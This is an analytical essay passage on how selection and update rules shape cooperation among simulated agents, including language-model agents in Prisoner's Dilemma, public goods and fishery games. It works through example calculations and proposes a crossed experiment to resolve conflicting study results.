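| Copy an agent, preferably a high earner | Replace a random neighbour | No |
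| Remove an agent, preferably a low earner | Copy a random neighbour | No |

Cooperation can benefit only if payoffs decide the second step, where the competitors are neighbours of the same agent. The Fermi rule compares two linked agents directly, so the same cancellation applies, and a network should not help unconditional cooperators under weak selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied a third rule, in which an agent chooses between its own strategy and those of its neighbours. The requirement rises to b/c > k + 2 because the agent also competes with its direct neighbours.

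These thresholds are high. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, b/c is 2, so agents that always give would not meet the death-birth condition even on a ring, where each agent has only two neighbours.

Whether birth or death should come first depends on what copying represents. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets death-birth as social learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and chooses among its neighbours' strategies according to their success. That fits a user who asks friends about their assistants. Birth-death would fit a user who recommends a successful assistant to a random friend, who then adopts it.

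In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) argue that natural populations follow neither birth-death nor death-birth order strictly, so a conclusion about cooperation should not depend on which one a model uses. An experimenter with no reason to prefer one order should run both.

### When agents update

Nowak and May's agents all update at once. Huberman and Glance argued in 1993 that such simulations can give very different results when agents update at different times.

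Suppose a grid contains one defector and otherwise only cooperators, and T = 1.5. The defector earns 12, so all eight neighbours copy it simultaneously and form a 3×3 block of defectors. The corner defectors now earn the most within the block, but they each touch only five cooperators and get 7.5. Every cooperator next to the block also touches another cooperator that earns 8, so none of them switch and the block never grows.

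If agents update one at a time and scores are recalculated after each change, the first neighbour to switch to defection has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 10.5. A cooperator outside the original block may update next, and it will copy that defector. Defection can then spread beyond the nine places where simultaneous updating would have confined it.

The number of games between updates also matters, even without a network. *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) examines a game in which cooperating pays more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0.01 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator gets 0.25 and the defector 0.75.

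If only one pair plays before each copying step, defectors take over from almost any starting mix. Payoffs then affect copying only when a cooperator plays a defector, and the defector is three times as likely to be copied. With ten games between copying steps, cooperators win as expected. A game that rewards coordination needed about 100 plays between steps. These numbers hardly depended on population size, so a larger population would not solve the problem.

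Roca and colleagues conclude from their survey and simulations that networks have no general effect on cooperation. Even for one type of network, the effect depends on the game and the update rule. They find a robust effect in coordination games, but reject the common view that spatial structure reliably helps cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) adds that the update rule also influences how much simultaneous updating matters.

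### Language models that see their neighbours' choices

In many network studies with language models, each agent sees what its neighbours did, sometimes with their payoffs, and decides what to do next. No agent copies another or has its strategy overwritten, so any change in cooperation comes from agents adapting during play.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, published in June 2026, used two networks from the original human experiment. One was a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with two to 16 neighbours each. Agents saw their neighbours' last choices and their payoffs, adjusted for the number of neighbours.

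Average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

| Network | Humans | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Grid, links reshuffled every round | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Unequal numbers, links reshuffled every round | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

Neither the humans nor the language models cooperated much more on one fixed network than on the other, although many theoretical models predict more cooperation when some agents have far more neighbours than others.

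The similar averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose Llama 4 as the closest match among nine models, and the others produced very different levels of cooperation. Llama 4 agents also varied less than humans did, especially on the grid, and reacted differently to their neighbours. Human cooperation rose roughly linearly as more neighbours cooperated. The model's response was often steeper, and on the grid the trend reversed after a defection. Replacing 20 per cent of the agents with random players made some results more human-like but did not correct these reactions.

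Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave 50 agents fixed personalities from the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types. The agents, based on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour. After 20 rounds, both agents cooperated on an average of 48 per cent of links in a regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, compared with 46 per cent when a few links were moved at random and 37 per cent when many were.

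Qiu argues that tight clusters protect cooperators and random shortcuts expose them. The study's own network statistics don't fit this explanation well. The regular network was the most cooperative but also the least clustered. Only 9 per cent of the possible links among an agent's neighbours existed there, compared with 34 per cent in the network with a few moved links.

Qiu also tested a network with a few highly connected agents, or hubs. Giving the five best-connected agents a cooperative personality raised mutual cooperation from 44 to 68 per cent, and giving them a competitive one lowered it to 28 per cent. Some of this effect is direct, since hubs play in a large share of the games. But agents also reacted to those around them. When Qiu removed the information about neighbours' behaviour, cooperation fell from about 45 to 25 per cent. Removing the history of each match made little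 difference.

If language-model agents tend to do what most of their neighbours do, their behaviour is closer to conformity than to copying success. Peña and colleagues found that adding conformity to a payoff-based rule helped cooperation on rings but weakened it on networks with hubs, because the hubs became easier for their less-connected neighbours to influence. Theories based purely on copying success may therefore predict the behaviour of such agents poorly.

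### Copying by rule and learning by reading

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (AAMAS 2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues ran the same game with both kinds of agent. Ten villagers fish from a shared lake. Each villager's catch is proportional to its effort and to the current stock, and the remaining fish reproduce. Villagers eat a fixed amount each round and starve if their wealth falls below zero. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager starves. Villagers meet at random, without a network.

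| | Rule-based agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Numbers for effort, monitoring and a catch limit | A sentence, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" |
| Learning from peers | Copy a random peer's numbers by the Fermi rule, with small changes | Read about others' effort and payoffs, then rewrite the sentence |
| Group norm | Median of the proposed catch limits | Written proposal that wins a vote |
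| Punishment | Possible if a catch exceeds the group's limit | The model decides whether to punish and whom |

Gupta and colleagues call both forms of learning "social learning", but only the rule-based agents copy strategies. The experimenter can set the selection strength in the copying rule to zero. The language-model agents have no such parameter, and may imitate the richest villager, follow the group norm or ignore what they read.

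Gupta and colleagues tested what kept the language-model villages going by removing the information about peers, the vote, or both. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, with ten runs per setting and at most 50 rounds per run.

| Version | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure is an inference. Gupta and colleagues report an overall average of 21.0, which appears to cover the four versions equally.

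Voting extended villages' survival much more than seeing how peers did. Information about peers lengthened survival by about one round when there was no vote, but shortened it by about four rounds when there was one. Villages that began with selfish strategies lasted 38.2 rounds on average when they had only the vote. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents who see others' payoffs may imitate short-term winners, which in this game can mean those who overfish. Results varied by model. With only the vote, GPT-4o villages lasted 16.7 rounds, while villages using the other models lasted 32.3.

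Survival is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. When fish reproduced quickly, some altruistic villagers caught too little and starved.

The evidence on punishment comes only from the rule-based agents. When the program switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation and the fish stock declined faster. Gupta and colleagues did not repeat this test with language models, so we can't tell whether punishment helped the villages of language-model agents. According to the parameter list, agents also lose nothing by punishing, which removes the usual temptation to leave punishment to others.

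The rule-based results are also harder to interpret because the paper's text and parameter list are inconsistent. The text describes selfish agents as punishing less than altruistic ones, but the parameter list gives selfish agents a punishment probability of 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 0 to 10 per cent for altruists. If the simulation used those values, the two types differed in an unintended way.

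When fish reproduced quickly, mixed populations of rule-based agents did best, probably because agents had more varied strategies to copy. Mixed language-model populations did not consistently do best. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lack of explicit copying, which left agents closer to their initial norms. That is plausible, but the two versions also differ in how agents represent strategies, choose norms and punish. A better test would keep the language models and add only the copying rule, so that the simulation sometimes overwrites a villager's sentence with that of a peer with a higher payoff.

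### Whether the agents adapt at all

Learning by reading can replace copying only if the models change their behaviour when circumstances change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a ten-round collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

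An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. The group does best by contributing nothing if p is below one half and exactly 120 units in total if p is above one half. At p = 0, a contribution is wasted.

Average contribution per player when all six used the same model:

| Model | p = 0, original prompt | p = 0, goal stated | p = 0.1, goal stated | p = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
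| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every risk level above zero. The "goal stated" prompt used neutral wording and stated that only a player's own payout mattered. It stopped most of the wasted contributions at zero risk (p = 0), but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which strategy paid more, but this barely affected their play.

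The models did react to other players, though often poorly. When they played with five scripted partners that always gave the same amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent. Qwen and Grok kept contributing large amounts after the group's success or failure was already certain.

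Even if individual models hardly respond to risk, a population can still respond through selection, as one model replaces another. Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from games they had already run to calculate what would happen if agents copied each other's model by the Fermi rule. The agents did not copy models during the games themselves.

With six agents, all in the same group, selection favoured Qwen. The player who contributes least in a group always keeps the most, whether or not the group succeeds. At p = 0.9, the selected populations reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. With 30 agents in randomly formed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because Qwen agents also suffered from the failures they caused. The results did not hold under weak selection, so they depend on the copying rule as well as the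 models.

### Words that overwrite their neighbours

A language-model simulation can also use true local replacement. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Words*, Suzuki and Arita (2025) placed 80 agents on a 16×16 grid and gave each the name of an animal. In every step:

1. Each agent tries to move to a random adjacent square.
2. It competes with a random neighbour. Google's Gemma 2 model answers which of the two animals is stronger, and the winner's word replaces the loser's.
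3. Each word has a 5 per cent chance of mutating. The model lists ten similar animals, and the program picks one at random.

Over ten runs of 300 steps, well-known animals gave way to powerful ones, such as blue whales, Bengal tigers and the extinct giant shark megalodon. More than 100 species appeared in each run. In a longer run with 200 agents, the malaria parasite eventually made up as much as 60 per cent of the population, although the starting list contained only common animals.

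The words have no payoffs from a game, so the model's judgement serves as fitness. The program queries the model only once per pair and reuses the answer. This saves money but makes any mistake permanent, including a bias toward whichever animal the prompt names first. Suzuki and Arita suspect that these fixed results let identical words spread too quickly, and propose allowing draws or choosing winners probabilistically.

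The same design could be used with texts that describe strategies for a social dilemma, with survival based on game scores instead of the model's judgement. But the winner would still overwrite a direct neighbour, and under weak selection, a network gives unconditional cooperators no advantage when replacement works this way. Cooperation would have a better chance if several neighbours competed to fill a randomly vacated place.

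## One set of payoffs under four rules

Two populations of 12 agents show how much the choice of rule matters when the game and payoffs stay the same. The figures below are hand calculations from published payoffs and game settings, not results from the studies. They assume that copies are exact and that every agent earns the average for its type. They are expected changes, so individual runs would vary around them.

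### Eight aggressive agents out of 12

Willis and colleagues published the average points per round for every pairing of attitudes in their 2025 experiment. These are the figures for the strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with the Default prompt, without noise:

| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
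| Cooperative | 1.42 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Neutral | 1.44 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Suppose eight agents are aggressive, two are cooperative and two are neutral, and each plays the other 11. Adding up the averages gives these scores:

Aggressive: 7 × 1.56 + 2 × 1.42 + 2 × 1.44 = 16.64.

Cooperative: 8 × 1.41 + 1 × 2.99 + 2 × 2.98 = 20.23.

Neutral: 8 × 1.47 + 2 × 2.98 + 1 × 2.98 = 20.70.

If everyone copies the best scorer, all 12 agents are neutral in the next generation.

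Truncation that keeps the top half retains the two cooperative agents, the two neutral agents and two of the eight aggressive ones. Each survivor stays and is copied once, so the next generation has four agents of each type, which is four fewer aggressive agents than before.

Aggressive agents hold 133.12 of the population's 214.98 points, so each step of a Moran process has a 61.9 per cent chance of copying one of them. It has a 66.7 per cent chance of removing one, so their expected number falls by 0.047 per step. Over twelve steps, which replace as many agents as the population contains, it falls by about 0.57.

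For the Fermi rule at β = 1, we divide each agent's average payoff per opponent by 5, the highest payoff in the game, which leaves a gap of only about 0.07 between aggressive agents and the others. An aggressive agent that looks at a cooperative or neutral peer copies it 52 per cent of the time, and a cooperative or neutral agent that looks at an aggressive peer copies it 48 per cent of the time. On average, 1.51 agents stop being aggressive in a generation and 1.40 become aggressive, a net fall of 0.10.

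The last figure depends heavily on the scaling. If the program used the raw totals from 1,000-round matches, scores would differ by thousands of points and agents would almost always copy the higher-scoring peer. The number of aggressive agents would then fall by 2.9 per generation, which is much closer to the result under truncation than to the result under the scaled Fermi rule.

### Six contributors in a public goods game

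In the second example, all 12 agents play one public goods game together, with contributions doubled. Six contribute and six free-ride. Contributors get 2 × 6 ÷ 12 = 1 unit each, and free-riders get 2.

Truncation and copying the best scorer both remove every contributor at once. In a Moran process, contributors have a third of the points but make up half of the population, so their number falls by about two over 12 steps.

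For the Fermi rule, we can rescale payoffs to between 0 and 1, as Willis and colleagues did in their 512-agent study. A payoff gap of 1 unit then becomes 0.375, and contributors lose 0.61 agents in the first generation.

Expected change in one generation, counting 12 Moran steps as one:

| Rule | Aggressive agents (8 at the start) | Contributors (6 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the best scorer | −8 | −6 |
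| Keep the top half | −4 | −6 |
| Moran process | −0.57 | −2.0 |
| Fermi rule, β = 1, scaled payoffs | −0.10 | −0.61 |

All four rules push in the same direction in each column. The payoffs set that direction, and the rule sets the speed.

A slow decline in cooperation can easily be mistaken for stability. Under the Fermi rule, if the number of contributors changed only by the expected amount each generation, about three would remain after five rounds of copying and one or two after ten. But chance moves the number by about 1.5 in a typical generation, more than twice the expected loss, and the number has a 47 per cent chance of staying the same or rising in the first generation. A researcher who ran this experiment once for five generations could report that cooperation had held up fairly well, even though contributors earn less than free-riders at every possible mix.

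The same applies to the first column. If we follow only the expected changes, the Fermi rule takes about 20 generations to halve the number of aggressive agents, while truncation takes one. We can therefore learn little about which game is better for cooperation by comparing two studies after the same number of generations, unless the studies used similar rules and selection strengths.

### Speed affects the end point too

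A rule with weaker selection takes longer, and the outcome of more runs depends on chance because drift continues while selection acts.

The fixation formula gives the size of this effect with Claude's payoffs. Each cell in the table is the share of runs that would end with only aggressive agents. The calculation treats cooperative and neutral agents as one type and assumes that agents under the Fermi rule update one at a time.

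| Aggressive agents at the start | No selection | Fermi rule, β = 1 | Moran process | Keep the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| 8 | 67% | 53% | 36% | 0% |
| 11 | 92% | 88% | 84% | 100% |

The Moran figures for four and eight agents are close to the 4 and 36 per cent that Willis and colleagues found in their simulations.

When eight agents start out aggressive, their type takes over in 53 per cent of runs under the Fermi rule and in none under truncation. An experimenter who only asked which type usually wins would name a different one under each rule. Comparing the results with the neutral baseline of 67 per cent avoids this mistake, because aggressive agents fall below it under both rules.

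The bottom row is different because aggression is the best reply to aggression in this game. Among 11 aggressive agents, a single cooperative agent earns 15.5 points and a single neutral agent earns 16.2, while the aggressive agents earn about 17. If there are two such agents, they earn more than the aggressive ones. The population therefore has two stable states, one with only aggressive agents and one with no aggressive agents.

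Truncation removes the lone peaceful agent immediately. In a Moran process, it may leave a copy by chance, and selection then favours both. Its type takes over in 16 per cent of runs, twice as often as it would without selection. So strict selection helps cooperation when a third of the agents are already peaceful, but it can keep the population aggressive when only one is. An experimenter who suspects that a game has two stable states should start runs from several mixes.

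In *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014) compared Moran-type processes with rules in which an agent copies a peer. The two kinds generally push a population in the same direction. But they give a single newcomer the same chance of taking over, in every game and at every selection strength, only if fitness rises exponentially with payoff and agents copy by the Fermi rule. This result assumes that copying depends only on the payoff gap and that the chances of copying at opposite gaps add up to 1.

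The Moran process in the table uses payoffs directly as fitness, so its results differ from those of the Fermi rule. If fitness were e raised to the power of the scaled payoff, the two columns would be identical. Wu and colleagues show that even then, the speed of change would generally differ. A researcher who replaces one rule with the other can therefore match where the runs end, but cannot also match how the population gets there in every game.

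### When the rule reverses the direction

The four rules produced selection in the same direction in the two examples because they all compared agents on the same scores. A rule that compares agents on something else can reverse that direction even when the payoffs are unchanged.

With ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, an aggressive agent averages 2.09 points a round against a cooperative one, which gets 1.55. Two cooperative agents playing each other get 3.00 each. Willis and colleagues point out that aggression lowers an agent's own payoff but lowers its opponent's even more.

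When a program adds up scores over all matches, aggressive agents in a balanced population earn less than the others. If the winner of each match replaces the loser instead, an aggressive agent only has to beat its opponent, and on average it beats both cooperative and neutral agents. Aggression would then tend to spread until every agent was aggressive and earned 1.81. Ranking also creates an incentive for spite, but the incentive is strongest here because each match acts as a population of two.

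Another reversal happens when agents compare their payoffs with what they could have earned instead of with other agents' payoffs. If contributions in the group of 12 are instead multiplied by 15, each unit an agent contributes brings it 1.25 units, so it earns more by contributing whatever the others do. With six contributors, each contributor gets 7.5 units and each free-rider gets 8.5. A free-rider that switched to contributing would get 8.75.

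All four rules would still reduce the number of contributors, because free-riders always earn 1 unit more. Without mutation, selection pushes the group towards everyone getting 1 unit, although they could have had 15. Foster and colleagues prove that contributors in such games make up at most half of the population, averaged over the long run, if mutation favours neither action. Under the Fermi rule with unscaled payoffs, the size of the multiplier makes no difference, because everyone receives the same share of the returns and the payoff gap stays at 1.

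Foster and colleagues also tested a rule in which an agent compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned it. Under this rule, cooperation could exceed one half. The equivalent for assistants would be a user who tries to work out whether a different assistant would be better for their own situation.

Even the strictness of one rule can reverse a result. Morsky and Bauch (2017), in *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices*, studied truncation among agents on a square grid. They used two games:

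- **Hawk-Dove:** aggression pays against an agent that gives way, but two aggressive agents do badly.
- **Stag Hunt:** cooperation pays best, but only if the other agent cooperates too.

When the cutoff depended on the population's performance, mild truncation reduced cooperation in Hawk-Dove and increased it in Stag Hunt. Strict truncation had the opposite effects. With a fixed cutoff score, cooperation first fell as the cutoff rose, and at high cutoffs the whole population died out. So a claim that truncation helps cooperation can be tested only if it specifies the game and the cutoff.

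### Why the 12-agent and 512-agent results disagree

Most of the 12-agent Moran results favour cooperation, while the 512-agent study found that selfish agents dominate in large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the selection mechanism or the population's scale could explain this, but the studies differ in many other ways:

| | 12-agent studies | 512-agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs | Three games in groups of 4 or 64 |
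| Rounds per match | 1,000 | 20 |
| Opponents | All 11 others | Random groups, four games per generation |
| Selection rule | Moran process, payoff as fitness | Fermi rule, β = 1, payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Updates per generation | At most one agent changes | Every agent compares itself with a peer |
| Mutation | None | 0.25% for each part of a label |
| Attitudes | Aggressive, cooperative, neutral | Selfish, Collective |
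| Models in one population | One | Three |
| Strategies | Drawn again for every match | Kept until the label changes |
| Information | The opponent's moves | How many others cooperated |
| Mistakes | 10% of moves in half of the conditions | None added |
| Result | Which type takes over | Average shares in the last 100 generations |

Only the results for pairs and for groups of 64 clearly conflict. In groups of four, selection slightly favoured Collective agents in the common-pool game, and the 12-agent studies had exceptions, such as the noisy runs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive agents beat the baseline.

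The best evidence on its cause comes from within the 512-agent study. In the public goods game, the Collective share was 40 per cent in groups of four and 11 per cent in groups of 64. The selection rule, population size, mutation rate and number of rounds were the same in both, so none of them alone can explain the difference. Group size and the incentives that change with it must have played a part.

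The results for GPT-5.4 Mini, the only model used in both Zúñiga Bolívar's 12-agent study and the current version of the 512-agent study, suggest the same conclusion. With the Default prompt in the 12-agent study, the model's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in less than 1 per cent of moves. They earned about 1.1 points a round against cooperative strategies, while cooperative strategies earned 3.0 against each other. The aggressive strategies took over in only 2 per cent of balanced runs. In the 512-agent study, the model's Selfish strategies for the public goods game cooperated in 9 per cent of the situations that Willis and colleagues tested. These strategies made up 9 per cent of the population when groups had four members and 65 per cent when groups had 64.

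In both studies, the same model wrote agents that rarely cooperated, but they did badly in pairs and well in large groups. One likely reason is that an agent playing in pairs can stop cooperating with a defector and carry on cooperating with everyone else. In a group of 64, it can only retaliate by no longer contributing, which hurts the other contributors as much as the free-riders.

The selection rule is a less likely explanation. With Claude's Default strategies, switching from the Moran process to the Fermi rule raises the expected share of aggressive takeovers from 36 to 53 per cent in the table above, which is still below the baseline. In the public goods example, the Moran process removes contributors faster than the Fermi rule. Changing the rule doesn't reverse the direction of selection in either example, but these are only two cases, and a game with several stable states could behave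 differently.

Mutation can't easily explain the selfish dominance either, because on its own it would pull the Collective share towards 50 per cent. The number of rounds might contribute, since all three models' Selfish strategies almost always defect in the final round, which is 5 per cent of a 20-round game and 0.1 per cent of a 1,000-round match. Population size probably matters too, because drift is weaker among 512 agents, so small payoff differences count for more.

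Selection also explains only part of why large groups did badly. Willis and colleagues had groups with fixed mixes of Selfish and Collective agents play without any copying. In the collective-risk game, larger groups of mostly Selfish agents had worse outcomes than smaller ones, for all three models. Some of the low welfare in groups of 64 therefore comes from how the strategies interact, regardless of the selection rule.

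### An experiment that could settle it

To find out which differences matter, researchers would have to change them separately and in combination. No published study has done this for these two lines of work. A crossed experiment could use the public goods game throughout, since it is a Prisoner's Dilemma when there are two players and contributions are multiplied by 1.5. Two contributors get 1.5 each, and two free-riders get 1 each. If only one player contributes, it gets 0.75 and the free-rider gets 1.75. The experimenter could then go from pairs to large groups without switching to a different kind of game.

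A first version could vary three things:

1. **Group size:** 2, 4, 16 and 64.
2. **Selection rule:** the Fermi rule at β = 1, a Moran process with exponential fitness at the same β, and a Moran process with payoff as fitness.
3. **Population size:** 64 and 512.

Everything else would stay fixed, including the strategies, 20 rounds per game and a mutation rate of 0.25 per cent. Each population should use strategies from only one model, so that an attitude can't spread just because it belongs to a successful model. Both kinds of process should also have the same number of copying opportunities between games. With 512 agents, that means 512 Moran steps for every generation of the Fermi rule.

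Comparing the two Moran versions helps separate the effect of the rule's form from that of selection strength. If the version with payoff as fitness were the only one to give a different result, the cause would probably be stronger or weaker selection, and changing β should reproduce that result.

Simulations need to test several group sizes because the effect of size may not be gradual. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) explored how group size affects language-model agents in a coordination task. A summary from the university City St George's recommends testing a range of sizes because behaviour can change in kind from one size to another. The task was not a social dilemma, so the results don't show at what size cooperation might collapse.

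The design has 24 combinations, so 100 runs of each would make 2,400 runs, four times as many as in the main experiment of Willis and colleagues. This is feasible because the strategies are code and no model has to be queried during play. On a server with 32 virtual processors, writing the strategies took Willis and colleagues one to two days, and each of their three analyses took a few hours.

Anyone reusing existing strategies in pairs would need to check them first. Willis and colleagues give one program as typical of Gemini's Collective strategies, and it always contributes if the multiplier is at least the group size minus one. In a pair that threshold is 1, so with a multiplier of 1.5 the agent would never retaliate. This one condition could then explain a poor result for Collective agents in pairs.

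With a multiplier of 1.5, each contributed unit returns 0.75 units to the contributor in a pair but only 0.02 in a group of 64. A second set of runs should therefore raise the multiplier with group size, to 48 in groups of 64, so that the private return stays at 0.75. If Collective agents recovered, the weaker incentive would explain their earlier losses. If they still lost, the more likely cause would be that agents in a large group can't retaliate against a single free-rider.

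If Selfish agents lost in pairs and won in groups of 64 under all three rules in the main runs, the selection rule could not be the main reason for the conflict. If the winner changed with the rule while group and population size stayed the same, the rule would matter. If Selfish agents won only in the population of 512, the next step would be to examine drift. If none of the three factors reproduced the conflict, the next step would be to vary the number of rounds and the mutation rate, starting with pairs and groups of 64.

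## How new strategies are written and how often they change

Selection determines which agents leave copies, but a copy may differ from its parent. In a classical simulation, mutation has a small probability of giving a new agent a different type, chosen at random. When a language model writes the new agent's strategy, every copy may differ, and the changes may be large and biased in one direction.

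### Four ways to change a strategy

The table compares Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, Pilgrim and colleagues' market, Suzuki and Arita's personality model, and Willis and colleagues' 512 simulated users.

| Experiment | How a strategy changes | Parents | Chance of mutation | Expected mutations per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor game | "Modify this advice to create your own strategy" | All six survivors | 100% of newcomers | 6 among 12 agents |
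| Market | "Rewrite the following system prompt with variation" | One | 100% of newcomers | 0.74 or 1.99 among 20 agents |
| Personality model | "Partly rephrase", towards cooperative or selfish | One | 5% of newcomers | 1.5 among 30 agents |
| 512 users | Random switch of model or attitude | One | 0.5% of all agents | 2.6 among 512 agents |

The 512-user study has more mutations per generation than the personality model, but each agent is only one-tenth as likely to mutate. It is the only one of the four with a classical mutation, in which the program changes one part of an agent's label at random. A Selfish Claude agent might become a Collective Claude agent or a Selfish Gemini agent, regardless of how much either type has been earning.

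Agents in that study copy labels faithfully, but an agent that copies a different label also draws a new program as its strategy, so counting only changed labels understates how much changes. Given the label shares that Willis and colleagues report for the public goods game in groups of four, up to about 200 agents would draw a new strategy in every generation.

The donor-game prompt differs most from classical mutation because new agents think step by step about what would succeed before writing a strategy. They can therefore improve on their parents' strategies by reasoning, while a random change of strategy can do so only by luck.

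Newcomers also blend the strategies of several parents. Suppose the six survivors donate 30, 40, 50, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, and every newcomer adopts the average. All six newcomers then donate 50 per cent, and only the survivors still have the unusual strategies. Blending passes on the survivors' average but removes differences that selection could act on later. Vallinder and Hughes do not report how the models weighted the six pieces of advice, so we don't know how much blending took place.

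Gupta and colleagues note that when language-model villagers rewrite their own strategies in the fishing game, the outcome depends on the model's biases, its sampling settings and the prompt.

The main reason to use a language model to rewrite strategies is that the results nearly always still make sense. Random edits would avoid the model's biases, but they rarely work on text or code. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), small language models reproduced by writing out the program that trains their offspring. Over three generations, 43 of 60 copies of the simplest program were exact, and the errors in the other 17 were all fatal.

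### Thirty personalities over 1,000 generations

Suzuki and Arita's model is an early example of evolving strategies written in words, and it ran for far longer than most later experiments. ChatGPT-4 wrote seven personality descriptions for the first 30 agents, ranging from selfish to cooperative. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 did everything else.

In each generation, every agent plays 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other agent, following the table of 16 moves that Llama 2 derived from the agent's description. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that each player gets 4 for mutual cooperation. Each move has a 5 per cent chance of flipping. The program then creates 30 offspring, choosing parents with probability proportional to their average payoffs. When an offspring mutates, the program picks at random whether the new description should sound more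 cooperative or more selfish.

Suzuki and Arita ran 15 trials and describe one in detail. In that trial, cooperation fell to about 5 per cent and stayed there until around generation 300. The dominant personality at this stage, "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely", cooperated after only one of the 16 histories. Cooperation then rose to about 55 per cent within 50 generations, fell to 40, and reached 75 per cent around generation 850 under personalities such as "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success". By generation 900, a more selfish personality had become dominant and cooperation was down to 15 per cent. The first version of the study, with ten trials, describes similar swings.

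Over all 15 trials, agents cooperated in 31 per cent of moves. Cooperation averaged 50 per cent in Suzuki and Arita's comparison version, which had no descriptions. In that version, the table of moves was itself the gene, and a mutation flipped one or two randomly chosen moves. They conclude that populations with descriptions got stuck in defection more often.

The two versions would probably differ even without selection, which weakens the comparison. Random flips alone produce tables that cooperate half the time. Llama 2's tables cooperated after about 10 per cent of histories for the most selfish starting personality and about 70 per cent for the most cooperative one, so the middle of its range is about 40 per cent. Part of the gap between 31 and 50 per cent may therefore come from how Llama 2 translates words into moves.

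Mutations were also larger with descriptions. A reworded description gets a completely new table, even if the new wording means almost the same thing. When Suzuki and Arita generated 50 tables for each starting personality, the balanced personalities gave the least consistent ones. If a personality were equally likely to cooperate or defect after every history, two of its tables would differ in eight of 16 moves on average. A small change in wording can therefore have a much bigger effect than flipping one or two moves, which fits the long quiet periods and sudden shifts in the results.

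A researcher who judged cooperation by reading the descriptions would have misclassified some personalities. Those described as "genuinely caring for others' feelings" while putting personal growth first were among the most successful at exploiting cooperators.

### Why the swings could continue

The mutation prompt can produce more cooperative or more selfish strategies, so neither cooperation nor defection is permanent. In each generation, Llama 2 wrote an average of 0.75 descriptions that were more cooperative and 0.75 that were more selfish. It would therefore have written about 225 descriptions that leaned towards cooperation in the first 300 generations. Most must have disappeared, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns little, but Llama 2 kept writing them until one spread.

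If the prompt had asked only for more cooperative versions, selfish personalities could not have returned reliably once they had died out. Cooperation might then have looked stable only because nothing was left to challenge it. To test whether cooperation can resist selfish strategies, an experimenter has to keep introducing them.

Mutations can still be biased when their direction is chosen at random, because the model may take larger steps in one direction than in the other. In one example, a single rewriting turned a personality whose self-interest frequently overrides collective goals into a "Collaborative spirit with a dash of self-motivation". Suzuki and Arita did not measure whether steps towards selfishness were equally large.

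### Cooperation that mutation alone keeps up

Cooperation can persist in a game that favors defection if rewriting turns defectors into cooperators often enough. A simple two-type model shows how much rewriting this takes. In every generation, copies replace the whole population, and cooperators leave a fraction s fewer copies than defectors. Rewriting then turns a fraction u of the defectors' copies into cooperators and a fraction v of the cooperators' copies into defectors.

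Share of cooperators after selection: y = (1 − s)x ÷ (1 − sx), where x is their share before.

Share after rewriting: y(1 − v) + (1 − y)u.

The mix of strategies settles where the effects of selection and rewriting cancel out. Without selection, the share of cooperators settles at u ÷ (u + v), where u is the probability that rewriting turns a defector into a cooperator and v is the probability of the reverse. If rewriting only turns defectors into cooperators, v is zero and, without selection, the whole population eventually cooperates.

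Share of cooperators with one-way rewriting: u ÷ s, or 100 per cent if u is larger than s.

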